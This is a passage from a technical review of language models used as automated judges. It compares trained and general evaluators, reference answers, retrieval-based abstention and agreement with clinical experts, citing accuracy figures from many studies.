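LLMBar contains pairs of answers in which only one follows the user's instruction. In four of its five test sets, the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. A similar pair for the dog owner would be reply A and a warm, well-written page about choosing a dog bed.

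On these four sets, the trained judges chose the right answer in 16.5% to 46.8% of the pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 64.2% to 76.6%. Accuracy far below 50% means the judges systematically preferred the wrong answer. On the ordinary set, the trained judges reached 53% to 70% and GPT-4 reached 93.5%.

A DeBERTa classifier did better than every trained generative judge on each misleading set, but it still got most pairs wrong in three of the sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer it. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also writes fluent text and did much better than DeBERTa.

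The researchers also asked the judges to assess single criteria. On HaluEval, the collection of true and hallucinated responses, they turned the trained judges' scores into labels using whichever cut-off worked best. Even so, Auto-J correctly labelled only 58.3% of question answers, 53.1% of summaries and 63.1% of dialogue replies, and a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus did worse on all three. GPT-4 correctly labelled 72.5%, 72.0% and 84.5%, respectively.

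When the researchers restored the judges' original prompts, which did not ask specifically about factuality, accuracy rose slightly in all six cases, so the instruction to check facts apparently did not help. On a safety test, however, Auto-J's accuracy was 86.88% with the adapted prompt and 71.77% without it.

These low scores on HaluEval are due more to a mismatch between training and task than to model size, since the much smaller DeBERTa detector that Chundru and Biswas trained on HaluEval scored far higher.

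Adding worked examples to the prompt did not improve the trained judges. With two to four randomly chosen examples, JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test fell from 68.17% to 41.14%. The examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on that test, from 75.78% to 64.86%. Asking GPT-4 to explain before giving its verdict raised its accuracy slightly, from 75.78% to 77.08%. Extra material in the prompt can therefore make a general evaluator less accurate, so any method that adds material needs its own test.

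### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a language model on one task with one fixed prompt turns it into a task-specific classifier. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new final layer that output only a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller.

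| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.44 | 72.37 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, label or score only | 82.16 | 70.87 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa | 81.30 | 72.27 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the larger models on three of the four tests. The researchers think it failed on the fourth, Auto-J, because many of the texts in that test are longer than the 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) that DeBERTa can read. DeBERTa was also weaker on the PandaLM test than its accuracy suggests, with an F1 of 51.75 compared with 60.78 for the text-generating Vicuna. It probably did worse on the rarer verdicts.

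The ability to write text added almost nothing to the verdicts, which favors the cheap classifier when the task will not change. A fine-tuned judge may also have lost the flexibility that made a language model attractive, which is a risk if the task will change.

### Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues' own solution, CascadedEval, keeps both kinds of model. The trained judge assesses every case, and GPT-4 reassesses the half about which the trained judge is least certain. The measure of uncertainty is the average entropy of the judge's output:

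uncertainty = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log pₜ(v)

T is the number of tokens in the output, and pₜ(v) is the probability that the judge assigns to token v at position t. If the judge's output is one token, with a probability of 0.95 for "A" and 0.05 for "B", the uncertainty is about 0.20. If both have a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. The researchers then subtract the uncertainty that the same model had before fine-tuning, to isolate the confidence that comes from training on the task. That confidence should be high only for cases that resemble the training data.

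On average over four test sets, the cascade raised JudgeLM's accuracy from 69.68% to 77.51% and Auto-J's from 69.08% to 77.22%. GPT-4 alone reached 78.92%. The cascade came within two points of that for half the GPT-4 fees, plus the cost of running the small judge. With Auto-J, it slightly beat GPT-4 on the two test sets that people had labelled.

Most of the improvement comes from using GPT-4 for half the cases. If GPT-4 had reassessed a random half, JudgeLM's expected average would have been (69.68 + 78.92) / 2 = 74.3%. Choosing the cases by uncertainty added about 3 more points. The method would help less with errors that the trained judge makes confidently, which may include a preference for fluent wrong answers. The cascade's results do not include LLMBar.

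### Broader training since 2024

The judges in that study are now old. Developers have mainly responded by training newer judges on more varied data, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) did in *CompassJudger-2*. They collected public judging data, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model redo the outdated judgments, and kept only the new judgments that matched human labels. They also varied the prompts and added questions with known answers, comparisons of writing style and ordinary instructions unrelated to judging. During training, the judge wrote an analysis of both answers and then a verdict, with an extra reward for getting the verdict right.

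The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 72.11 on four judging benchmarks, compared with 57.27 for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. That was about the same as DeepSeek-V3 (71.86) and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (71.91). Fine-tuning a judge does not have to destroy its general abilities. This model scored 74.49 on a standard test of instruction following, compared with 73.20 for its starting model, while two earlier 7-billion-parameter judges scored only 54.90 and 44.18.

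The average probably overstates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that the starting model scored 23.23 on the JudgeBench benchmark, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Qian and colleagues later reported a score of 57.66 for the same model, so the low figure may reflect strict scoring of unusable or inconsistent verdicts. Using the later score would reduce the average gain from 15 points to about 6. The 32-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2 gained only 2.5 points over its own starting model.

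The later study *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised judges still do not consistently beat general models. The most accurate existing model overall was a general model, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It beat Skywork-Critic, a specialised judge of the same size, on three of four benchmarks. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content, DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.17% and Skywork-Critic scored 74.50%.

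The same paper also shows how good a small trained judge can be. To create the training data, several models with 260 billion parameters in total judged pairs of answers and discussed their disagreements. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the same verdict as people had, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write out such a discussion by itself. It beat every existing model in the comparison on all four benchmarks. Training raised its score on RM-Bench from 72.25% to 87.54%. Further training on 200 to 500 labelled examples for each benchmark added 1 to 3.5 points.

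This judge takes 1.5 minutes to make 100 comparisons, compared with 2.9 minutes for the full panel of models and 1.0 for a conventional 32-billion-parameter judge. The general models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not show whether the small judge can match the leading models of 2026. The training rewarded the right format, correct verdicts, and changes of mind that led to correct verdicts, but it did not check whether the simulated speakers described the answers correctly.

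*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared five specialised models with the general model Qwen2.5-7B on eight tasks with custom criteria, such as recognising text that could harm a brand or reveal personal information. All five had a lower average F1 than the general model. The two ShieldGemma models, which filter unsafe content, did about as well as random guessing. Prometheus 2, which is designed for custom criteria, beat the general model only on the personal-information task.

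Some of the failures are unsurprising, because four of the five models are safety filters that were not designed to follow new criteria. One of these, Granite 3 Guardian, beat the general model in four of the six categories within its intended use. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that Prometheus 2 did poorly because it had not been trained on yes-or-no verdicts and had no reference answers. The test had only 534 items, all labelled by one person, and did not include newer judges such as CompassJudger-2.

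Biskupski and Kleber also asked six general models to review and correct their own first judgments. Nearly all the results got worse. Small models had the largest drops, while GPT-4o's F1 fell by about 0.01. Asking a model to review its judgment without new information is therefore a poor remedy, and this is a reason to supply evidence from outside the model.

### Annotated examples of hallucinations

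The company Vectara moved from a small trained detector to a general evaluator. Since 2023, it has ranked language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, using its own detector, HHEM. The current open version has 110 million parameters. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), who include Vectara staff, tested it on four sets of human-labelled summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on texts with hallucinations and its accuracy on texts without them.

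HHEM averaged 67.1% when another model first split each summary into separate claims, and 65.8% on whole summaries. It beat several larger models, but GPT-4o reached 77.4% without any training for the task.

To improve on both, the researchers built FaithJudge, which shows a general evaluator examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Its main test uses FaithBench, a collection of 75 articles, each with ten summaries by different language models. Annotators marked the problem passages in every summary and classed them as unwanted, benign (true but absent from the article) or questionable. When the evaluator assesses a summary, it receives the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations.

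Suppose the source is the dog owner's message, and one of the nine summaries is "The owner adopted a two-year-old dog," with a note that the message gives no age. The note should help the evaluator notice the same problem in "The owner adopted an elderly dog."

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the evaluator, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. The same model scored 68.8% with the best prompt that contained no examples. Both scores exclude summaries whose worst problem was benign or questionable. When the researchers counted these summaries as hallucinated, o3-mini scored 77.6% with FaithJudge and 65.2% without examples.

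FaithBench is unusually difficult because its articles were selected for disagreement among HHEM, GPT-4o and other detectors. The examples still raised balanced accuracy by 4 to 10 points on three tasks from another collection, RAGTruth.

FaithJudge found 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, but it also flagged 27 (13%) of the 203 summaries that annotators had judged consistent with the article. These apparent false alarms are the closest thing in these results to evaluator hallucination, though a few may be correct, because Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistakes in the human annotations.

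As the evaluator saw more annotated example summaries, it caught noticeably more of the real hallucinations in other models' summaries. However, it also wrongly reported hallucinations in slightly more of the good summaries.

The main drawback of FaithJudge is that someone has to annotate several summaries of an article before it can assess a new summary of that article. A public ranking can spread this work over many models by reusing the same articles. A hospital that summarises a different record every time would have no annotated examples of that record. FaithJudge also uses a single evaluator instead of several to save computing costs.

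The effort seems worthwhile for ranking models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and FaithJudge ordered 6 of those pairs differently from the human annotations, compared with 16 for HHEM.

Examples may have helped here because they closely matched the task, whereas randomly chosen ones made GPT-4 less accurate in the study by Huang and colleagues. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is uncertain.

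### A reference answer

References are easier to obtain, because a strong language model can write them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a reference for each instruction in five datasets of answer pairs that humans had judged. Eleven weaker open models then chose the better answer in each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The researchers' prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as an example of a successful answer. It tells the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matches it, and disfavor content that goes beyond it.

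With the new prompt and a reference, the judges agreed with people on 79.1% of comparisons on average, up from 72.3% with a basic prompt and no reference. The new prompt without its reference reached 73.7%, so the reference accounts for most of the gain. The judges also need clear instructions for using it. An older prompt that included the same references with little guidance reached only 74.0%.

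The gains depend heavily on how good the judge already is:

| Judge | Basic prompt | New prompt without reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |

The weakest judges improved by around 20 points, while Llama-3.1-70B gained less than one. GPT-4o also gained less than one point when it used references it had written itself. When judges scored one answer at a time, references raised the open models' accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%.

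Better references may help strong judges a little more. A researcher rewrote 23 of the GPT-4o references for LLMBar's misleading pairs without seeing the answers being compared. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of 319 pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. However, Shi and colleagues had picked those 23 cases because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its accuracy on them could hardly fall. GPT-4.1's similar gain, from 86.7% to 88.6%, is somewhat better evidence because the researchers had not picked the cases based on its errors.

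With this method, mediocre references also did Llama-3.1-70B no harm on average, although they barely helped. On four of the test sets, it scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

References are cheap. In a related experiment, 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3 cost about $40, and each reference can be reused for every answer to the same instruction. Taking a majority vote over five references instead of using one raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3% and required five times as many judgments.

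Conversation remains difficult to evaluate because one message can have many good replies. RefEval improved on the basic prompt by 13.2 points on LLMBar's misleading pairs but by only 2.1 on MT-Bench. If the reference reply to the dog owner is "That's normal, she'll come out when she feels safe," the instruction to discourage extra content could lead the judge to penalize reply A's useful question about food. The judge returns only its choice, so the study cannot show whether references make rationales more accurate.

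### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A judge that receives a reference may ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. In one example, the question is about the best goalkeeper, and the reference changes from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. Because the judge only has to decide whether a candidate answer matches the reference, it should accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

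The table gives accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type, such as another person or place.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

The judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, so the judges could follow the procedure, but their own knowledge overrode it. Adding worked examples, more detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt did not solve the problem. Under the definition of evaluator hallucination used here, such a judge has changed the task, because it checks whether the answer is true instead of whether it matches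 the reference, as the user asked.

Lee and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not fix this weakness, and the Qwen results support that conclusion. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary one. The weakness may therefore be small in the leading models of late 2026.

Following the reference closely helps when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. But when the reference is wrong, doing so would lead a judge like GPT-5 to mark a true answer as incorrect.

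Incomplete references cause a similar problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 answers that human annotators judged factually correct but that were marked incorrect in a dataset because they did not match its references. LLM judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339. Judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

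The same study found that a match with a reference is much more reliable than a mismatch. Out of 624 answers, judges with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. This suggests that a judge should accept an answer that matches the reference and look for other evidence when an answer does not match.

A judge can also write its own reference answer, without a stronger model or a human. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this makes a judge better at recognising wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly itself. On questions it gets wrong, its performance falls because it compares correct answers with its own mistake. If asked to explain why it rejected a correct answer, the judge could easily report a flaw that isn't there.

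### Looking up evidence

Retrieval gives the judge documents instead of a finished answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that uses retrieval only when the judge is unsure. The judge first decides from its own knowledge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is below a threshold, t₁, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the titles, short extracts and URLs of the top results to the prompt, and has the judge try again. If the judge's uncertainty is now below a second threshold, t₂, the system accepts the new verdict. If not, it gives no verdict and marks the case for human review.

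The researchers choose the thresholds with a set of answers whose correctness they already know. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts, m, and the wrong ones among them, w. The observed error rate is w / m, but the true rate could be higher by chance. They therefore calculate an upper limit:

upper limit = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w)

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, a standard tool for estimating proportions. With δ = 0.05, the true error rate for a given pair of thresholds is below this limit with at least 95% confidence. The researchers choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts among those whose limit is no higher than the error rate the user will tolerate.

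Suppose the user will tolerate an error rate of up to 20%, and one pair of thresholds accepts 200 verdicts. If 28 are wrong, the observed rate is 14% and the upper limit is about 19%, so the pair qualifies. If 32 are wrong, the observed rate is 16% but the upper limit is about 21%, so the pair fails.

At a tolerated error rate of 20%, the system accepted about 45% of the verdicts that the 14-billion-parameter judge Qwen3-14B gave on one set of trivia questions without a search. The rest needed a web search and a second judgment, and some then needed a person. Choosing the thresholds takes more work, because the judge has to assess every answer in the labelled set both with and without search results. Badshah and colleagues report that the system accepted substantially more verdicts than either method alone while keeping to the target error rate.

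The guarantee holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, but the researchers try many pairs and choose the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. They also report a stricter version that corrects for this. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the labelled set, so a sudden change of topic could raise the real error rate, as it can for a trained judge. The labels come from automatic comparisons with reference answers, so incomplete references are a problem here too. The guarantee covers wrong verdicts but not false statements in the judges' brief explanations.

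The system does not check whether the pages it finds are true. If a page is vague or contradicts others, the judge may remain uncertain and abstain. A clear but false page is more dangerous, because it could make the judge confident in the wrong verdict. If such pages are as common in the labelled set as in later use, the errors they cause count towards the limit and make the thresholds stricter, but the thresholds do not protect against false pages that appear later about a new subject.

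Web search also supplies only some kinds of missing knowledge. It could help a judge assess the advice in reply A by confirming that newly adopted dogs often hide, but it could not reveal the shelter's own rule about asking whether the dog is eating.

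## Does broad pre-training leave evaluators short of task knowledge?

In the DRE paper, Zhao and colleagues write that the "broad pre-training scope" of LLMs "limits task-specific knowledge", and that the models may therefore hallucinate when they evaluate text.

This explanation has two steps: broad pre-training causes a shortage of task knowledge, and the shortage causes hallucination. A small trained model could improve an evaluator's scores even if both steps were wrong, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. For example, a few hundred labelled replies could teach a model the shelter's rule but would be a poor way to teach it veterinary medicine.

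### The works that DRE cites

The DRE paper cites three works for this explanation, and none of them measures hallucination by an evaluator.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied text embeddings rather than evaluators in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*. They trained Mistral-7B, a general language model, to produce embeddings for tasks such as search, and it beat the best earlier model by 2.4 points on a benchmark of 56 datasets. They treat broad pre-training as an advantage. Small BERT-style models benefit from an extra stage of contrastive training on huge numbers of text pairs, but Mistral gained little from it, which the researchers attribute to its extensive pre-training. Their closest point to DRE's claim is that LLMs lack recent and private information, which retrieval can partly supply.

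*LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) uses a single prompt to have an LLM score chatbot replies for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. Lin and Chen mention dependence on clear prompts as a limitation but did not compare different wordings, although Zhao and colleagues describe the work as identifying significant sensitivity to the prompt. Lin and Chen did try changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 and adding a reference answer. Neither change had much effect, and the average Spearman correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.360 and 0.378.

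Their results are also evidence against the idea that a general model needs help from a small trained one. On six sets of rated replies, Claude 1.3 with their prompt had an average Pearson correlation of 0.472 with human ratings, while four small trained evaluators averaged between 0.300 and 0.313. The small models did about as well as Claude only on some sets. DEB, which Sai and colleagues trained on everyday conversations, scored 0.337 on one set of such conversations, where Claude scored 0.318. USL-H, which combines three small models, nearly matched Claude on another set (0.688 versus 0.710) but fell far behind on a third (0.201 versus 0.604). All these small models are older than DRE's classifier, which might do better.

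The remaining citation concerns position bias. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to 80 questions. Swapping the order of the answers changed the result for 37 questions. When the much weaker Alpaca-13B replaced ChatGPT, the swap changed only 4 results, so order mattered more when the answers were closer in quality.

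The researchers reduced the bias without teaching GPT-4 anything about the task. They had it explain before scoring, repeated this three times in each order, and averaged the scores. Agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 52.7% to 62.5%. The annotators themselves averaged 71.7%, which is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. The paper suggests that LLMs pick up biases from the internet text used in pre-training. That would connect pre-training to unfair scoring, but it differs from DRE's explanation, which is that pre-training leaves the model short of task knowledge.

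*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that position bias is generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that larger size and longer reasoning reduce it. The study covers the order of answer options and the position of information in a prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. Still, it doesn't support the idea that using a small model would by itself reduce this bias.

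### Breadth or a lack of training

The small model in DRE also started with broad pre-training, but unlike the LLMs, it was then trained on labelled replies. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether breadth itself does harm, which would require giving several models the same task training and varying only the breadth of their pre-training.

The limited evidence is against the idea that broad pre-training leaves evaluators short of task knowledge. GPT-4 recognised far more of the good replies in one test than GPT-3.5 did, although the two models differ in many ways besides pre-training. Fine-tuning on labelled answers clearly improved Zangooei and colleagues' Qwen3-8B judges, which kept their broad pre-training. Both results suggest that a general model has had too little training on the task. This claim is more modest than DRE's and much better supported.

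### A mathematical link between pre-training and hallucination

A stronger argument that pre-training causes hallucination comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They relate writing to a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random errors. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must also make errors when it writes:

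writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The term δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training data at that threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small. A question about a person's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 10% of statements and δ is 0.01, it must write a wrong answer at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 18.5% of the time.

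Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. The researchers show that a model's error rate on such facts after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Very little of this carries over to a bare score. A judge that chooses between answer A and answer B is already sorting. For questions with exactly one right answer among C choices, the limit becomes:

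error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible sorting error rate

With two choices, the multiplier is 1, so the formula implies only that a judge will make mistakes if the answers are hard to tell apart. With a scale from 1 to 5, the multiplier is 1.6, but the formula assumes that one score is right and the other four are wrong. That assumption doesn't fit cases where human raters disagree about whether reply A deserves a 4 or a 5.

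The theory applies better to rationales, which are generated text, but the result about rare facts still covers only some of their errors. That result could explain why a judge wrongly accepts an unusual drug dose. It cannot explain why a judge wrongly reports that reply A recommends a vet, because the judge has the whole reply in front of it. That error is more like one Kalai and colleagues found when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counted correctly. The researchers attribute the failure mainly to a poor model for the task, and in this case more careful reading fixed it.

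The definition of hallucination is another obstacle. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory does not define truth by meaning. In that version, a fact is a statement that could appear in the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, an accurate remark about a chatbot reply written this morning would be a hallucination. The 2025 version instead divides responses into valid ones and errors, which suits evaluation better.

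Breadth is not the cause of hallucination in either version. The result about birthdays depends on how often each fact recurs, so a narrow collection of veterinary manuals would lead to the same problem if it mentioned many facts only once. The limits also apply to models straight after pre-training, whereas evaluators have usually had further training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after this training because most tests reward a guess over "I don't know".

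Scoring prompts often create the same incentive by accepting only a number as an answer. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a judge that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, and should say "I don't know" instead. This could reduce confident errors without adding task knowledge.

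### General models with no training as judges

If general models were badly short of task knowledge, those not fine-tuned for judging should make poor judges. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 such models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a solution by one of two other models, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The questions came from eight datasets covering mathematics, science and general reasoning. A program set the reference labels by comparing each solution's final answer with the correct one.

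The table gives the judges' accuracy over 64,824 judgments, both when they could give only a verdict of up to 10 tokens and when they could use up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

| Judge | Parameters | Quick verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.15 | 65.53 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.22 | 87.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.56 | 87.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.45 | 86.62 |
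| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.79 | 83.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.51 | 87.93 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.55 | 87.17 |

The better models of 4 to 14 billion parameters agree with the reference labels about 88% to 90% of the time on average, but agreement varies widely by subject. The top judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics and 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about how a passage should continue. Across all the judges, the gap between mathematics and general reasoning ranged from under 10 points to nearly 40.

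These figures are weak evidence about task knowledge, because the judge has the correct answer and mainly has to compare it with the solution being judged. For the mathematics datasets, it also has a worked solution, which may account for part of the advantage. A judge can also reach high accuracy by accepting nearly every solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time, so accepting every solution would give about 89% accuracy.

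Some of an evaluator's apparent gaps in knowledge disappear when it reasons before giving a verdict. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B was right on 71.43% of its quick verdicts and 94.55% of its verdicts after reasoning. The model gained no new knowledge between the two runs, yet a small classifier that beat its quick verdicts would have appeared to supply missing knowledge.

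Skill at checking answers also does not guarantee skill at rating quality. Phi-4, the best judge in the table, ranked only ninth at scoring conversations from MT-Bench, with a Spearman correlation of 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first with 0.57. These correlations are with the scores of two much larger models, so they do not show how well either model agrees with people.

### Disagreement with specialists

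The evidence that evaluators fall short is clearer in specialist fields. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 instructions in each field. The experts agreed with LLM judges on which answer was better overall 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

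Judges have improved a great deal since then, but they still disagree with experts. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compares specialists with LLM judges on questions that clinicians asked while working. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average correlation of 0.467 with the specialists, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.267. The judges also reported bigger differences between the systems than the specialists did. Both models were recent in June 2026, although their makers have since released newer ones.

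*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) gives a more favourable picture by using agreement among physicians as the baseline. On one set of diagnostic cases, Claude agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time. On emergency-room cases, the figures were 91% and 88%. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini was the best judge, with 68% agreement, compared with 28% to 30% for Claude and GPT-5. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

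The judges in this study scored answers against a rubric, a written list of what earns points. In the study with the lower correlations, the judges chose the better of two answers without seeing worked examples. The rubric may therefore explain part of the difference, although the studies also used different questions and measures of agreement.

A general shortage of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain all of these failures, since the same model can match physicians on one task and fail badly on another. The pattern of errors can help identify the cause, but agreement rates alone cannot. At least five causes are plausible, and each suggests a different remedy.

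| Possible cause | Errors to expect | Most promising remedy | Can a small classifier supply what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody taught the evaluator this task's labelling standard | Scores that are consistently too high or too low | Labelled examples | Yes, if its labels follow the standard |
| "Good" has many meanings, which the evaluator averages | Good agreement on some criteria and poor agreement on others | A sharper rubric | Only the meaning in its labels |
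| Specialist facts are rare in the training data | Mistakes only where the verdict depends on such a fact | Retrieval | Rarely |
| The evaluator prefers fluent text | Polished wrong answers beat plain right ones | Misleading examples, or separate scores for accuracy and style | Partly |
| The evaluator shares the blind spots of the model it judges | Missed errors of the kind its own model family makes | A different model, or a person | Only if its labels come from elsewhere |

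### An unfamiliar labelling standard

An evaluator may know plenty about dogs and still give a reply a 5 where an animal shelter would give it a 4. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* contains likely examples of this kind of mismatch in medicine. Three commercial judges scored the same responses with the same rubric. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three on one set of difficult cases, but on a set of landmark cases the scores it gave averaged 59%, 15 points below the physicians' average. Gemini matched the physicians' average on the landmark cases but scored too low on the difficult set.

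Labelled examples are the natural remedy, and a small classifier trained on them is most useful here. But if an evaluator scores everything 15 points too low, a user could estimate the gap from a few labelled cases and add 15 points to each score. A classifier becomes worthwhile when the evaluator's scores differ from the labels in a more complicated way. Either way, the user would need labels for each task, since GPT-5 was too strict on one set of cases and comparatively generous on another.

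Examples in the prompt may be enough for a large evaluator. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of judges and clinicians, cites 2024 work in which Krolik and colleagues improved a judge of medical answers with a few examples and some general guidelines. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, examples can improve performance overall, but using each answer label equally often in them can worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

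### Many meanings of "good"

Pre-training exposes a model to many people's ideas of a good reply. A vet may care most about accuracy, while a worried pet owner wants kindness. If the prompt asks only for "quality", the evaluator may blend these ideas into a score that none of those people would give.

This would make evaluators agree with humans more on some criteria than on others, as several studies have found. On one of Lin and Chen's datasets, the same model and prompt correlated with human ratings at 0.428 for relevance but only 0.206 for content. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

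More task knowledge cannot remove all of the disagreement between evaluators and experts, because experts also disagree with one another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* reports that, on complex reasoning tasks, models agreed with physicians almost as much as physicians agreed with one another.

A more precise rubric can settle which meaning counts, if the evaluator can apply it. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues tested this on automatically written oil and gas drilling reports. One reference describes a 12¼-inch assembly and depths of 6,213 to 6,401 feet, while the generated report describes a 12½-inch hole and depths of 6,250 to 6,350 feet. Their detailed prompt lists eight weighted criteria, and matching the main operation counts for half the score.

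Only models with at least 70 billion parameters kept track of such details effectively, and instructions based on expert annotations helped larger models more. The researchers think that small models misjudge individual criteria, and that a detailed rubric then builds those mistakes into the score. They also recommend having a separate program add up the points. The small models tested here worked from a prompt, and one trained on expert labels might do better.

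A trained classifier can learn very well the one meaning of "good" that its labels capture, but no other. DRE's classifier learned only to judge whether a reply fits a conversation. Its labels contain no direct information about how engaging a reply is, although the human ratings used to test it also covered engagement.

### Rare specialist facts

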